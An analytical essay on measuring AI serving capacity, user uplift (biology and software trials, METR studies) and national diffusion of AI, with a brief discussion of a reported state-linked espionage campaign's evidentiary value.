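The amount of text in a token varies between developers because each uses its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one tokenizer turns a page into 500 tokens and another turns it into 750, the second service reports 50% more output for the same page. Text in a language that was rare in the data used to build the tokenizer also usually takes more tokens than the same text in English, so a service with many users writing in such languages can report more tokens without answering more questions.

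A token from a large model also takes more computation than one from a small model. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so its tokens need about ten times as much computation as those of a dense model with 5 billion. A model that reasons at length before answering also produces many more tokens for the same question, which doesn't always improve the answer.

Counting input probably causes the largest distortion. Suppose an agent takes 100 turns and each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. The final text is 100,000 tokens long, but the model receives the whole conversation again at every turn, so it processes about 5 million tokens in total. In the sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed on V4-Pro, the typical request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output.

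Google recently said it was serving 1.2 billion tokens a second, which very likely includes input. Epoch AI assumes eight input tokens for each output token and gets about 130 million output tokens a second. Epoch's 25-to-one ratio for coding agents would give 46 million. Google's total comes to about 104 trillion tokens a day, and China's statistics bureau has claimed several hundred trillion for the whole country. Nobody can tell from those totals which is doing more work without knowing the models and the share of input.

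Token counts are still useful for tracking one service over time if its models and customers stay roughly the same, but at companies growing as fast as these, the models and customers usually change.

### Users, prices and queues

User numbers are an even worse measure of capacity. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to Epoch AI, or over 23 million per person per day. Someone who sends a chatbot ten requests a day, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, uses 90,000 tokens. By that comparison, serving the average Meta employee takes as much capacity as serving about 260 such users.

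Prices can show scarcity, but they also reflect model size and the seller's profit. Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. Epoch guesses that Kimi's developer charges close to cost while OpenAI keeps about half the price, which would explain only part of the gap. A price rise for the same model is better evidence of a shortage.

Rationing and waiting times are the most direct signs that an actor is short of serving capacity. In 2026, Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. An outsider can also buy access and compare how long the first token takes to arrive at noon and at midnight. But a queue shows only that demand exceeds capacity, not how large that capacity is. Anthropic had one of the largest supplies of compute in the world when it cut quotas, and a company with no demand for its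 model will have no queue, however little compute it has.

### Revenue per H100-equivalent

Revenue per H100e is an attempt to put results and resources in one number:

revenue per H100e = annualised revenue ÷ H100e available

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $30 billion at the start of 2026, of which Anthropic earned $9 billion and OpenAI about $21 billion. Dividing each company's revenue by the middle estimate of its compute gives $12,000 per unit of compute for OpenAI and $7,600 for Anthropic. Uncertainty in the chip counts alone widens these figures to $9,600 to $16,800 for OpenAI and $5,200 to $10,700 for Anthropic, so the ranges overlap.

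| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per H100e, end of 2025 | $12,000 | $7,600 |
| Counting only compute for inference | $24,000 | $19,000 |
| Revenue of end of March 2026, chips of end of 2025 | $14,000 | $25,000 |

OpenAI's lead shrinks when research chips are excluded. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, while Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion, or about 40% of the total, on inference, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic's chips were split in the same proportion as its spending, OpenAI's lead would fall from 59% to 27%. A laboratory that invests heavily in its next model will score poorly on the unadjusted measure. Laboratory staff also use their own finished models, which brings in no revenue. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about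 every month.

The date matters even more. By the end of March, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly about $30 billion a year and OpenAI's about $25 billion. Comparing those revenues with the chips each company had in December puts Anthropic well ahead. This exaggerates Anthropic's lead if it added chips faster than OpenAI did, but its compute would have had to grow by about 75% more than OpenAI's in one quarter to eliminate the lead. An analyst could have ranked either company first by choosing a date three months earlier or later.

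The companies also record sales differently. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its own share, as You and Bye point out. If that share is 20%, a $100 sale adds $100 to Anthropic's revenue and $20 to OpenAI's. OpenAI also serves around a billion people, and those on free accounts use chips without paying for a subscription, though some may pay later.

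A developer with low revenue may still serve many tokens if its prices are low. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If their prices per token were 7.5 times lower, as Kimi's are compared with GPT-5.5's, that revenue would pay for about 75% as many tokens. The real price gap across all these firms' products is surely different.

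### Whether the world is running short

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and all providers together process grows about tenfold. If demand for large models grows at that rate, it will eventually exceed capacity.

How soon demand would overtake supply depends on the length of the inputs and on today's demand, which Epoch puts anywhere from 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. Epoch got that range by supposing that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could supply about 6 billion tokens a second for typical coding requests. Demand would overtake that supply in about five months at the high estimate and about three years at the low one. For inputs of 128,000 tokens, supply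 falls to 500 million a second, and the high estimate of demand is already eight times that.

The chips in this calculation provide only about 40% of the world's AI compute, and Epoch assumes that they all serve one model. More seriously, the tenfold growth is in tokens of every kind. If much of it comes from small, cheap models or from agents rereading long conversations, demand for large models is growing more slowly than the total. Supply may also be growing faster than Epoch first thought. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated that capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold over the past year, while arithmetic speed had grown 2.6-fold. Growth of 4.6-fold narrows the gap with the tenfold growth in tokens but doesn't close it.

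Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) argued in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion that year. Given this and Anthropic's quotas, some leading companies were probably short of capacity in 2026, whatever the total capacity worldwide.

The clearest evidence from China is that DeepSeek attributes its limited V4-Pro service to a lack of high-end hardware, which EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* also reports. Supply figures are consistent with this explanation, though a company has reasons to blame its suppliers. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that decode depends on, at 73 times Huawei's. Chinese chips also come with software that Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes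 as bug-prone and poorly documented.

China's capacity includes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies run, as well as Huawei's supply. LMSYS notes that Nvidia's H20s are still widely deployed. An operator still using the older software in August 2026 could have gained as much from the team's update as from buying a second fleet of chips.

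## Whether users get results from a model they can access

Two people with access to the same model can get very different results from it. Benchmarks don't capture this difference, because the testers choose the prompts, tools and computing time, then publish the score as a measure of the model alone. Results depend on the user as well as the model, so an analyst has to test the two together.

Part of the difference comes from elicitation, since some users draw much more out of a model than others. Uplift measures what the user gains. For a given user, task and time limit:

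uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it

Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 5% to 25% and an expert's from 80% to 90%. The beginner's uplift is 20 percentage points and the expert's is only 10, but the expert is still far more likely to succeed. Someone worried about what a model lets beginners do needs to know the uplift, while a customer choosing a contractor needs to know the final chance of success. Researchers often give uplift as a ratio, which makes gains from a low starting point look large. In this example, the ratio is 5 for the beginner and about 1.1 for the expert.

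"Without the model" also needs a definition. It can mean working with no help, with a search engine or with last year's model, and the measured uplift is different for each.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference was the harness, the software that shows the model each game and passes on its moves.

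Under ARC Prize's standard harness, the model has to write its own notes and choose which to carry forward. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that changes how much the model reasons as it plays:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's context management | Cost in thousands of dollars, standard harness | Cost in thousands of dollars, OpenAI's context management |
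|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

Extra reasoning helped a lot under the standard harness and hardly at all under the other one. It also lowered the total cost, probably because a model that reasons more wastes fewer moves. A user who turned the effort down to save money would have paid more for a worse result. (The score with no reasoning was higher than the score with a little, so the relationship isn't smooth.)

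Both harnesses are useful: the standard one compares different companies' models under the same conditions, and the other shows what a customer can get by using the features OpenAI built for its model. But scores from one shouldn't be compared with scores from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made this comparison, setting Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a huge improvement over Sol, but the other 37 points of its 99.9% came from the set-up.

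ARC Prize also tried a third harness in which Astra could write and run code. For one maze game, the model wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize treats this as a result for the model and its tools together, because the human players used for comparison had no such tools. An analyst studying a real user would want that combined result, since a company or a criminal can also add tools.

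Users also differ in how much run-time compute they use. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and one at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). This nearly tenfold gap had grown since September. The heaviest users did not necessarily get ten times as much done.

### Four finishers against five

AI models do very well on biology exams, often better than experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether models help beginners in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. 77 of them could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet with its AI tools blocked. Everyone had 39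 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and the people judging the results didn't know who had used a model.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The measured uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, but it would have been positive if two more people in the model group had finished.

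Too few participants finished for the trial to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting a beginner's chance of finishing by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

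Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with models would finish, compared with 12% of those without. At 27%, about 21 people in the model group would have finished. Only four did, which is far too few for bad luck to explain, so the forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was. They may still have been right about how much the models helped, because their predictions imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's confidence interval.

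Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in the trial in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. On this estimate, there is about an 85% chance that access helped at all, and a threefold improvement is unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

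People with models also got further through the work. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with models reached the step than of people without them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has already passed the earlier ones.

Unskilled use of the models may explain part of the weak result. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work. On the one task with enough successes to check, people who used the models more did no better. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers probably weren't the main problem. Beginners may not have known what to ask or which answers were wrong.

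### Beginners, experts and borrowed skill

The idea that AI helps beginners most comes largely from trials of older tools. One study pooled experiments at three companies involving 4,867 software developers, some of whom got an assistant that suggested code completions. Those with access finished 26% more tasks, and the less experienced developers gained more, according to Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026). They gained more partly because they were more likely to use the tool at all.

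Another trial gave data science problems to 573 BCG consultants who weren't data scientists. HeadTopics' *AIでドーピングしたコンサルの実力は* reports that those with GPT-4 did better on all three kinds of problem than those with ordinary web resources. But the researchers found no sign that the consultants had learned anything they could use without the model. A user like this loses most of the uplift when a provider closes the account, which matters if officials are relying on providers to cut off dangerous customers.

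The consultants with GPT-4 were also more likely than the others to end up expecting it to solve problems that it couldn't. A user who trusts a model too much may accept bad work, so regular access doesn't necessarily make someone better at using it.

### Timing software developers

METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, has run the best-known trials of experienced programmers. The programmers listed tasks they meant to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

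METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI now seemed to save time. The ten developers who came back from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

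The second trial probably understates the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back jobs they didn't want to complete without it. Holding back jobs can greatly reduce the measured saving. Suppose a developer has ten equally long jobs, and AI saves 60% of the time on three of them and 5% on the other seven. The true saving is 21.5%, but if the developer holds back the three jobs where AI helps most, the trial measures 5%.

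Timing the work had also become difficult because some developers worked on another task while an agent finished the first. METR (2026) concluded that its developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that the new data were only very weak evidence of how much faster.

METR's latest experiment avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both from Anthropic, and gave them eight working hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a cleaner comparison than the second trial, but it covers a single task with an easily measured result. It also measures the gain over an older model, so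 it can't show how either group would have done without AI.

Estimates without a control group tend to be higher. METR (2026) analysed records of seven of its own technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated that AI sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR's analyst regards this as a rough upper limit on the true gain, because people use AI most where it helps most. For example, if AI makes a programmer ten times as fast at tasks that used to fill 8 hours of a 40-hour week, those tasks now take 48 minutes. The week's work then takes 32.8 hours, which makes the programmer about 1.2 times as fast overall.

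Some of the time saved is also on work that nobody would have done without AI. A researcher might use AI to build an elaborate interactive chart in minutes. It might have taken days by hand, but without AI the researcher would have made a plain chart instead. For this reason, METR (2026) asked the 349 technical workers it surveyed how much more value they were creating with AI, rather than how much faster they were working. METR's *Featured Research* reports a median answer of between 1.4 and 2 times, and warns that there are reasons to doubt even that.

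A company can gain much less speed from AI than its staff estimate for their own work. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent more than two months examining the company's internal data and found that its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. The public can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, the comparison suggests that analysts shouldn't multiply a company's research capacity by the speedup its staff report.

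### More code than finished software

Software development leaves a record at every stage, so researchers can follow AI's effect from writing code to the finished product. Programmers save changes in small batches called commits, then submit a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the changes and add them to the shared program. Eventually they publish a new version, called a release.

Managers often count pull requests because the records are easy to get. In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in ten months.

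He et al. estimated AI's contribution by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracting the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with practice, doubling only after roughly nine months of use. Under the strictest comparison, which removes the effect of company-wide changes in each month, the gain was 1.5-fold. Unlike the trials of older tools, this study found no clear difference between junior and senior developers.

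This company was a favourable case because it put no limit on how much AI its developers could use. Even there, the gains were mostly in newer projects, and old code barely benefited. Each reviewer also had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and more and more of them went through without a human comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, but lightly checked code may contain faults that take longer than a few months to appear.

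A pull request is still an intermediate product, and the gains from AI shrink as work moves from writing code to releasing software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 people to compare developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. Those who used every generation of AI tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as they would have without AI. Their commits rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and their releases by 30%.

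Demirer and colleagues blame the stages that people still have to do themselves. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work that arrives from an earlier stage and the human effort at the next one. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean not at all. If both matter equally at a given stage, and both start at 1, the formula is:

output = (½ × incoming work⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

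The power of −3 comes from 1 − 1 ÷ 0.25. If human effort stays the same, output rises by 24% when incoming work rises to 2.8 times its old level, and by only 26% when incoming work rises without limit. The example assumes equal weights, but it shows why a company that already produces more code than it can review gains almost nothing from a faster coding tool.

Releases may also overstate the benefit, because nobody uses some of the software. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. Either the extra apps were poor or users hadn't discovered them yet. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, where a programmer may already know exactly who needs it.

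Company data show a similar pattern. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms before and after they adopted AI tools. With agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the rate at which firms completed planned features didn't change significantly, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026). Pull requests took 49% longer to be accepted, and the share that reviewers sent back for correction almost doubled. Code output rose far less than on GitHub, probably because a firm's total includes staff who rarely use the agents.

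A firm can ease the bottleneck by moving people into review, and the firms in this study raised the share of staff doing review by 14%. Two firms with the same model and equally good programmers could therefore get different results if only one reorganised its work.

### What a successful attack proves

Analysts can't run randomised trials on spies or criminals, so they rely partly on cases that become public. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes the Chinese state sponsored. Anthropic says the group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them, with the model doing most of the work and people stepping in for important decisions.

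If Anthropic's account is right, at least one actor could get an available model to do most of the work of a real intrusion, which a benchmark could only have suggested. The case also gives a date by which this was possible, and indicates that a capable group could do it without training its own model.

But one success isn't enough to calculate a success rate. Three known break-ins could come from five attempts or five thousand, and only the second would suggest that most users fail. Anthropic can look for misuse only on its own service, and it may miss the most careful users. A group that runs downloaded weights on its own chips leaves no record with any provider. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many similar failed attempts it had found.

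The case is even weaker as evidence of uplift, because a state-backed group presumably had skilled people and other tools, and might have broken into the same organisations without AI by using more staff or time. To estimate what the model added, an analyst would need to know what the group could do before using it, perhaps from its earlier campaigns.

Trials can miss rare successes because they measure typical users. Suppose access to a model raises the success rate of attempts at some harmful act from 1% to 2%. A trial with 150 people would almost certainly miss the difference, but 10,000 attempts would produce 100 more successes. For dangerous uses, a small uplift across many users can matter as much as a large uplift for a few.

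### When the model needs less help

The trials in which people had to guide the model at every step may already understate what users can do, because an agent that completes a task by itself needs less from its user. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight.

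A simple calculation shows how this could change uplift:

chance of success with the model = chance that the model succeeds alone + (chance that it fails × chance that the user rescues the task)

Suppose a beginner can rescue 5% of the agent's failures and an expert 60%. With an agent that succeeds alone 23% of the time, the beginner succeeds 27% of the time and the expert 69%. With one that succeeds 46% of the time, the beginner reaches 49% and the expert 78%. The beginner's chance has nearly doubled, while the expert's has risen by about an eighth. (The rescue rates are invented.)

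This calculation is too favourable to beginners in one respect, because it assumes that anyone can give the agent a clear task and recognise when it has failed. OpenAI's figures come from the work of professional researchers. Success also depends heavily on the type of work. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 25% of those that involved writing the software for running finished models.

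Output doubled over nine months at He and colleagues' company, which suggests that practice with AI still matters. Such practice is different from expertise in the job itself. More autonomous models could make programming skill less important and increase the value of knowing how to direct several agents at once.

Some of the older trials are more outdated than others. In the BCG trial, the researchers deliberately chose problems that GPT-4 couldn't solve without human judgement, and a current model might solve some of them alone. METR measured its 19% slowdown with tools from early 2025, and its later data suggest a speedup. Laboratory work may change more slowly, since a chat model can't handle the equipment. But Hong and colleagues expect beginners to get better at using AI and note that newer biology tools make fewer mistakes. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate,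 and their figure of 1.4 is for beginners using the chat models of summer 2025.

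## Whether a country puts AI to work

A country's results from AI depend on how widely and how well its firms and public bodies use it. Political scientists dealt with a similar problem long before AI, because some states with large economies or armies turned out to be much weaker than they looked.

### Resources, performance and military results

Some indices of national power once ranked the Soviet Union and Iraq as significant powers, but the Soviet Union collapsed from within and Iraq's forces fought ineffectively. In *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, a RAND report for the US Army, Tellis, Bially and colleagues (2000) concluded that analysts should study how a country turns its resources into power. They wanted to help intelligence agencies recognise future rivals of the United States.

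Their framework has three parts, and each has a rough equivalent in AI:

| Part | What it covers | Equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| National resources | Technology, enterprise, people, capital, physical resources | Chips, models, engineers, money |
| National performance | Pressure from other countries, the state's capacity to govern, the country's ideas and aims | Whether institutions and firms can put AI to use |
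| Military capability | What the armed forces receive, how they convert it, how well they fight | Whether the armed forces get results from AI |

Tellis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the armed forces. Two armies with equal budgets, troops and equipment can still perform very differently in combat. The causes may include training, organisation, willingness to innovate, and relations between generals and politicians.

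The framework produces a detailed profile of one country rather than a score. Tellis and colleagues say that it can't compute a country's power automatically and isn't suited to comparing many countries. They also allow for specialists' judgement and admit that some data may be too hard to collect. As a result, two specialists could fill in the same profile and disagree about how powerful the country is.

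They also treat military strength as the final expression of national power. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, disagrees, because superior forces don't reliably decide even armed conflicts, let alone peaceful competition. Only the first two parts of the framework are much use for judging whether AI is improving a country's hospitals or factories.

Kitchen warns against treating resources as if they were power, as a chip count encourages, and against the opposite mistake of inferring power only from success. The United States failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, but few people would say it was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s.

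### A measure that subtracts costs

The political scientist Michael Beckley wanted a single number that would still allow for some of these differences. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), he argued that the usual indicators count a country's wealth and military assets without deducting what it spends on policing, protecting and serving its own people. They therefore overrate countries with large, poor populations. Beckley wanted to measure what remains after those costs, but they are hard to add up for every country and year, so he used a proxy:

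net power ≈ GDP × GDP per person

GDP is a proxy for the size of an economy, and GDP per person is a proxy for its efficiency. A populous but poor country scores well on GDP and badly on GDP per person.

The choice of proxy can greatly change how countries compare. David Kang, an international relations scholar, argues that because China has four times as many people as the United States, it could match the size of the US economy with a quarter of its GDP per person. Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per person, would then put China at only a quarter of America's net power (1 × 0.25).

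Kang was commenting on the work of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technology spreads. In his reply in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding prefers a measure like Beckley's and compares China today with Japan in the early 1990s. Japan's GDP then reached 71% of America's, and its GDP per person peaked at about 85% of America's. Multiplying the two gives Japan 60% of America's net power. China's GDP is now around 65% of America's, but its population is four times as large, so its GDP per person is about 16% of America's. That gives China about 11% of America's net power, even though its GDP share is close to Japan's.

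But the two Japanese figures can't come from the same set of prices. Japan had about half of America's population, so a GDP of 71% of America's would mean 142% per person, and a GDP per person of 85% would mean a total of only 43%. One figure probably uses market exchange rates, while the other adjusts for Japan's high prices. Japan's net power is 101% of America's if market exchange rates are used for both figures, and 36% if both are adjusted for prices.

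The result is this sensitive because GDP enters the formula twice, which squares any error in it. Kitchen notes that Nigeria's reported GDP rose by 89% overnight in 2014, when its statisticians updated their methods. Beckley's measure would have made Nigeria 3.6 times as powerful, although the country itself had not changed.

The measure has better evidence behind it than most. Beckley found that it predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than gross indicators did. When he replaced the usual measure with it in recent studies from leading journals, it fitted the data better in most of them.

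Those tests don't settle whether the formula is right. Great powers have fought few wars, and the outcome often depends on which side cares more. Kitchen argues that any single score for national power involves arbitrary choices about what to count and how to weight it. He doesn't discuss Beckley's measure, but the objection applies to it. If the formula used the square root of GDP per person, China would have 26% of America's net power instead of 11%, and no theory establishes which version is correct. GDP per person is also an imprecise measure of efficiency, since a country can be rich because it has oil.

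For AI, the greater problem is that Beckley's measure describes a country as a whole. It may show which country has more to spend after meeting its basic needs, but not whether that country's firms know how to use a language model.

### Why the inventor may not benefit most

Ding's research deals with that question more directly. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have many uses, keep improving and make other technologies more valuable. In his view, a country gains lasting economic power by spreading such a technology through its economy, whether or not it made the original breakthrough. As he put it to the host of a China podcast in Kuo (2025), *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, what matters is the connection between a country's Silicon Valleys and its Iowa Cities. (Ding grew up in Iowa City.)

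He set out the argument in a 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He opposes the theory that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries. The two theories make different predictions about several historical cases.

Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, and of basic chemical processes across many sectors. A century later, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because computers spread faster and further through the American economy, especially in services.

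The Japanese case is good evidence against the theory of leading industries, which predicted a change of leadership that never happened. It is weaker evidence for Ding's own theory, because Japan had other disadvantages. Kang points to its smaller population and reluctance to reform. He thinks Japan's slow growth, just under 1% a year between 1990 and 2019, is more informative about the country than a difference in the spread of technology. Both explanations could be partly right, because a country that resists reform may also be slow to reorganise its offices around computers.

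Ding thinks education largely determines how fast a technology spreads. A country needs a broad base of engineers who can adapt the technology to ordinary businesses, as well as a few brilliant researchers. For example, workers learned mechanics at evening lectures during Britain's industrial revolution, and universities created computer science degrees in the computer age. He also tested the idea statistically by comparing many countries' training of software engineers with their use of computers.

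Economists use the related term absorptive capacity for the ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge. It often describes a single firm, while diffusion capacity describes the whole country. If one large bank adopts a foreign AI model within weeks but thousands of smaller firms never manage to, the bank has high absorptive capacity but the country has low diffusion capacity.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who also contributed to the roundtable, want Ding to specify in advance which institutions work. Otherwise an analyst might call a country's training system effective because the technology spread there, and then use the training system to explain the spread. Ding accepts that he hasn't identified the exact arrangements, and says they changed from one industrial revolution to the next. That makes his theory hard to apply to a new technology, because nobody knows yet which arrangements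 suit it best.

Timing is another difficulty. Daniel Drezner objects that people can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that its benefits can take a generation to appear. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom didn't come until the 1990s. If AI follows the same course, a country could be building a decisive lead today that doesn't yet show in its growth figures.

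### China's diffusion deficit

Ding uses this argument to question the common view of China as a technological superpower. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024), he argues that most assessments give too much weight to a country's ability to produce new technology. A country has a diffusion deficit when it is much better at producing technology than at spreading it. Assessments that look only at invention will overestimate how long such a country can keep growing fast.

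Ding compares two sets of indicators. China has risen quickly in research spending, scientific papers and patents, but it does less well on training software engineers, getting businesses to adopt digital technology, and the general use of information technology. Ding concludes that the United States is better placed to spread AI through its economy.

Ding (2023) made the same argument to the US Senate's intelligence committee, but said that it applied especially to economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A spy agency with a few hundred experts doesn't need AI to be widely used in the rest of the country's economy.

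China's more recent record is mixed. The idle local data centres support Ding's view, as do the companies that gave up on buying all-in-one AI servers because they lacked the skills to maintain them.

On the other hand, the official estimate of several hundred trillion tokens a day suggests very heavy use, whatever its exact meaning. The country's internet research centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. The government also explicitly aims to spread the use of AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027.

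Ding's theory depends on firms changing how they produce things, so consumer use, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe, doesn't refute it. Still, 515 million users make it unlikely that China is slow to adopt AI in general. If there is a deficit, it is probably in business use that requires engineering work, where the evidence is thinner and often comes from companies selling AI.

Kang offers another reason to doubt that the deficit will last. According to Ding's own book, 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 came from higher productivity rather than from more labour, capital or education. China must have been good at using other countries' technology then. But copying proven methods from richer countries is easier than finding new uses for a technology everybody is still learning about, so the earlier record may not carry over to AI.

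AI might also spread differently from earlier technologies. A factory needed engineers to replace steam engines with electric motors, but an office worker can start using a chatbot without help. Agents may eventually do some of the technical work of connecting AI to a firm's own systems, which would make a shortage of engineers matter less. Wei and Solingen similarly ask whether AI could become the main driver of its own diffusion. But a firm still has to decide which jobs to change and who checks the results, and that kind of work limited the software companies described earlier.

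Dependence on foreign technology could also matter. Wei and Solingen point out that Ding focuses on institutions inside each country, although many firms now rely on platforms and standards from abroad. A country whose businesses all use an American model through an American cloud may have excellent diffusion, but could lose it if the supplier withdraws the service.

### How to build a readiness index

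Governments usually want a figure before there is enough historical data to produce one, so several organisations publish indices of how ready countries are for AI. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, first published in 2024, covers 174 economies. It combines measures of digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics.

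The builders of such an index typically put each indicator on a common scale from 0 to 1:

score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If internet access ranges from 20% to 100% of the population across countries, a country with 80% scores 0.75. The builders then average the indicators in each category, and average the category averages to get the final score.

The weights can decide which country comes first. These two countries are invented:

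| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Skills | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Innovation | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Regulation | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Average with skills counted twice | 0.66 | 0.70 |

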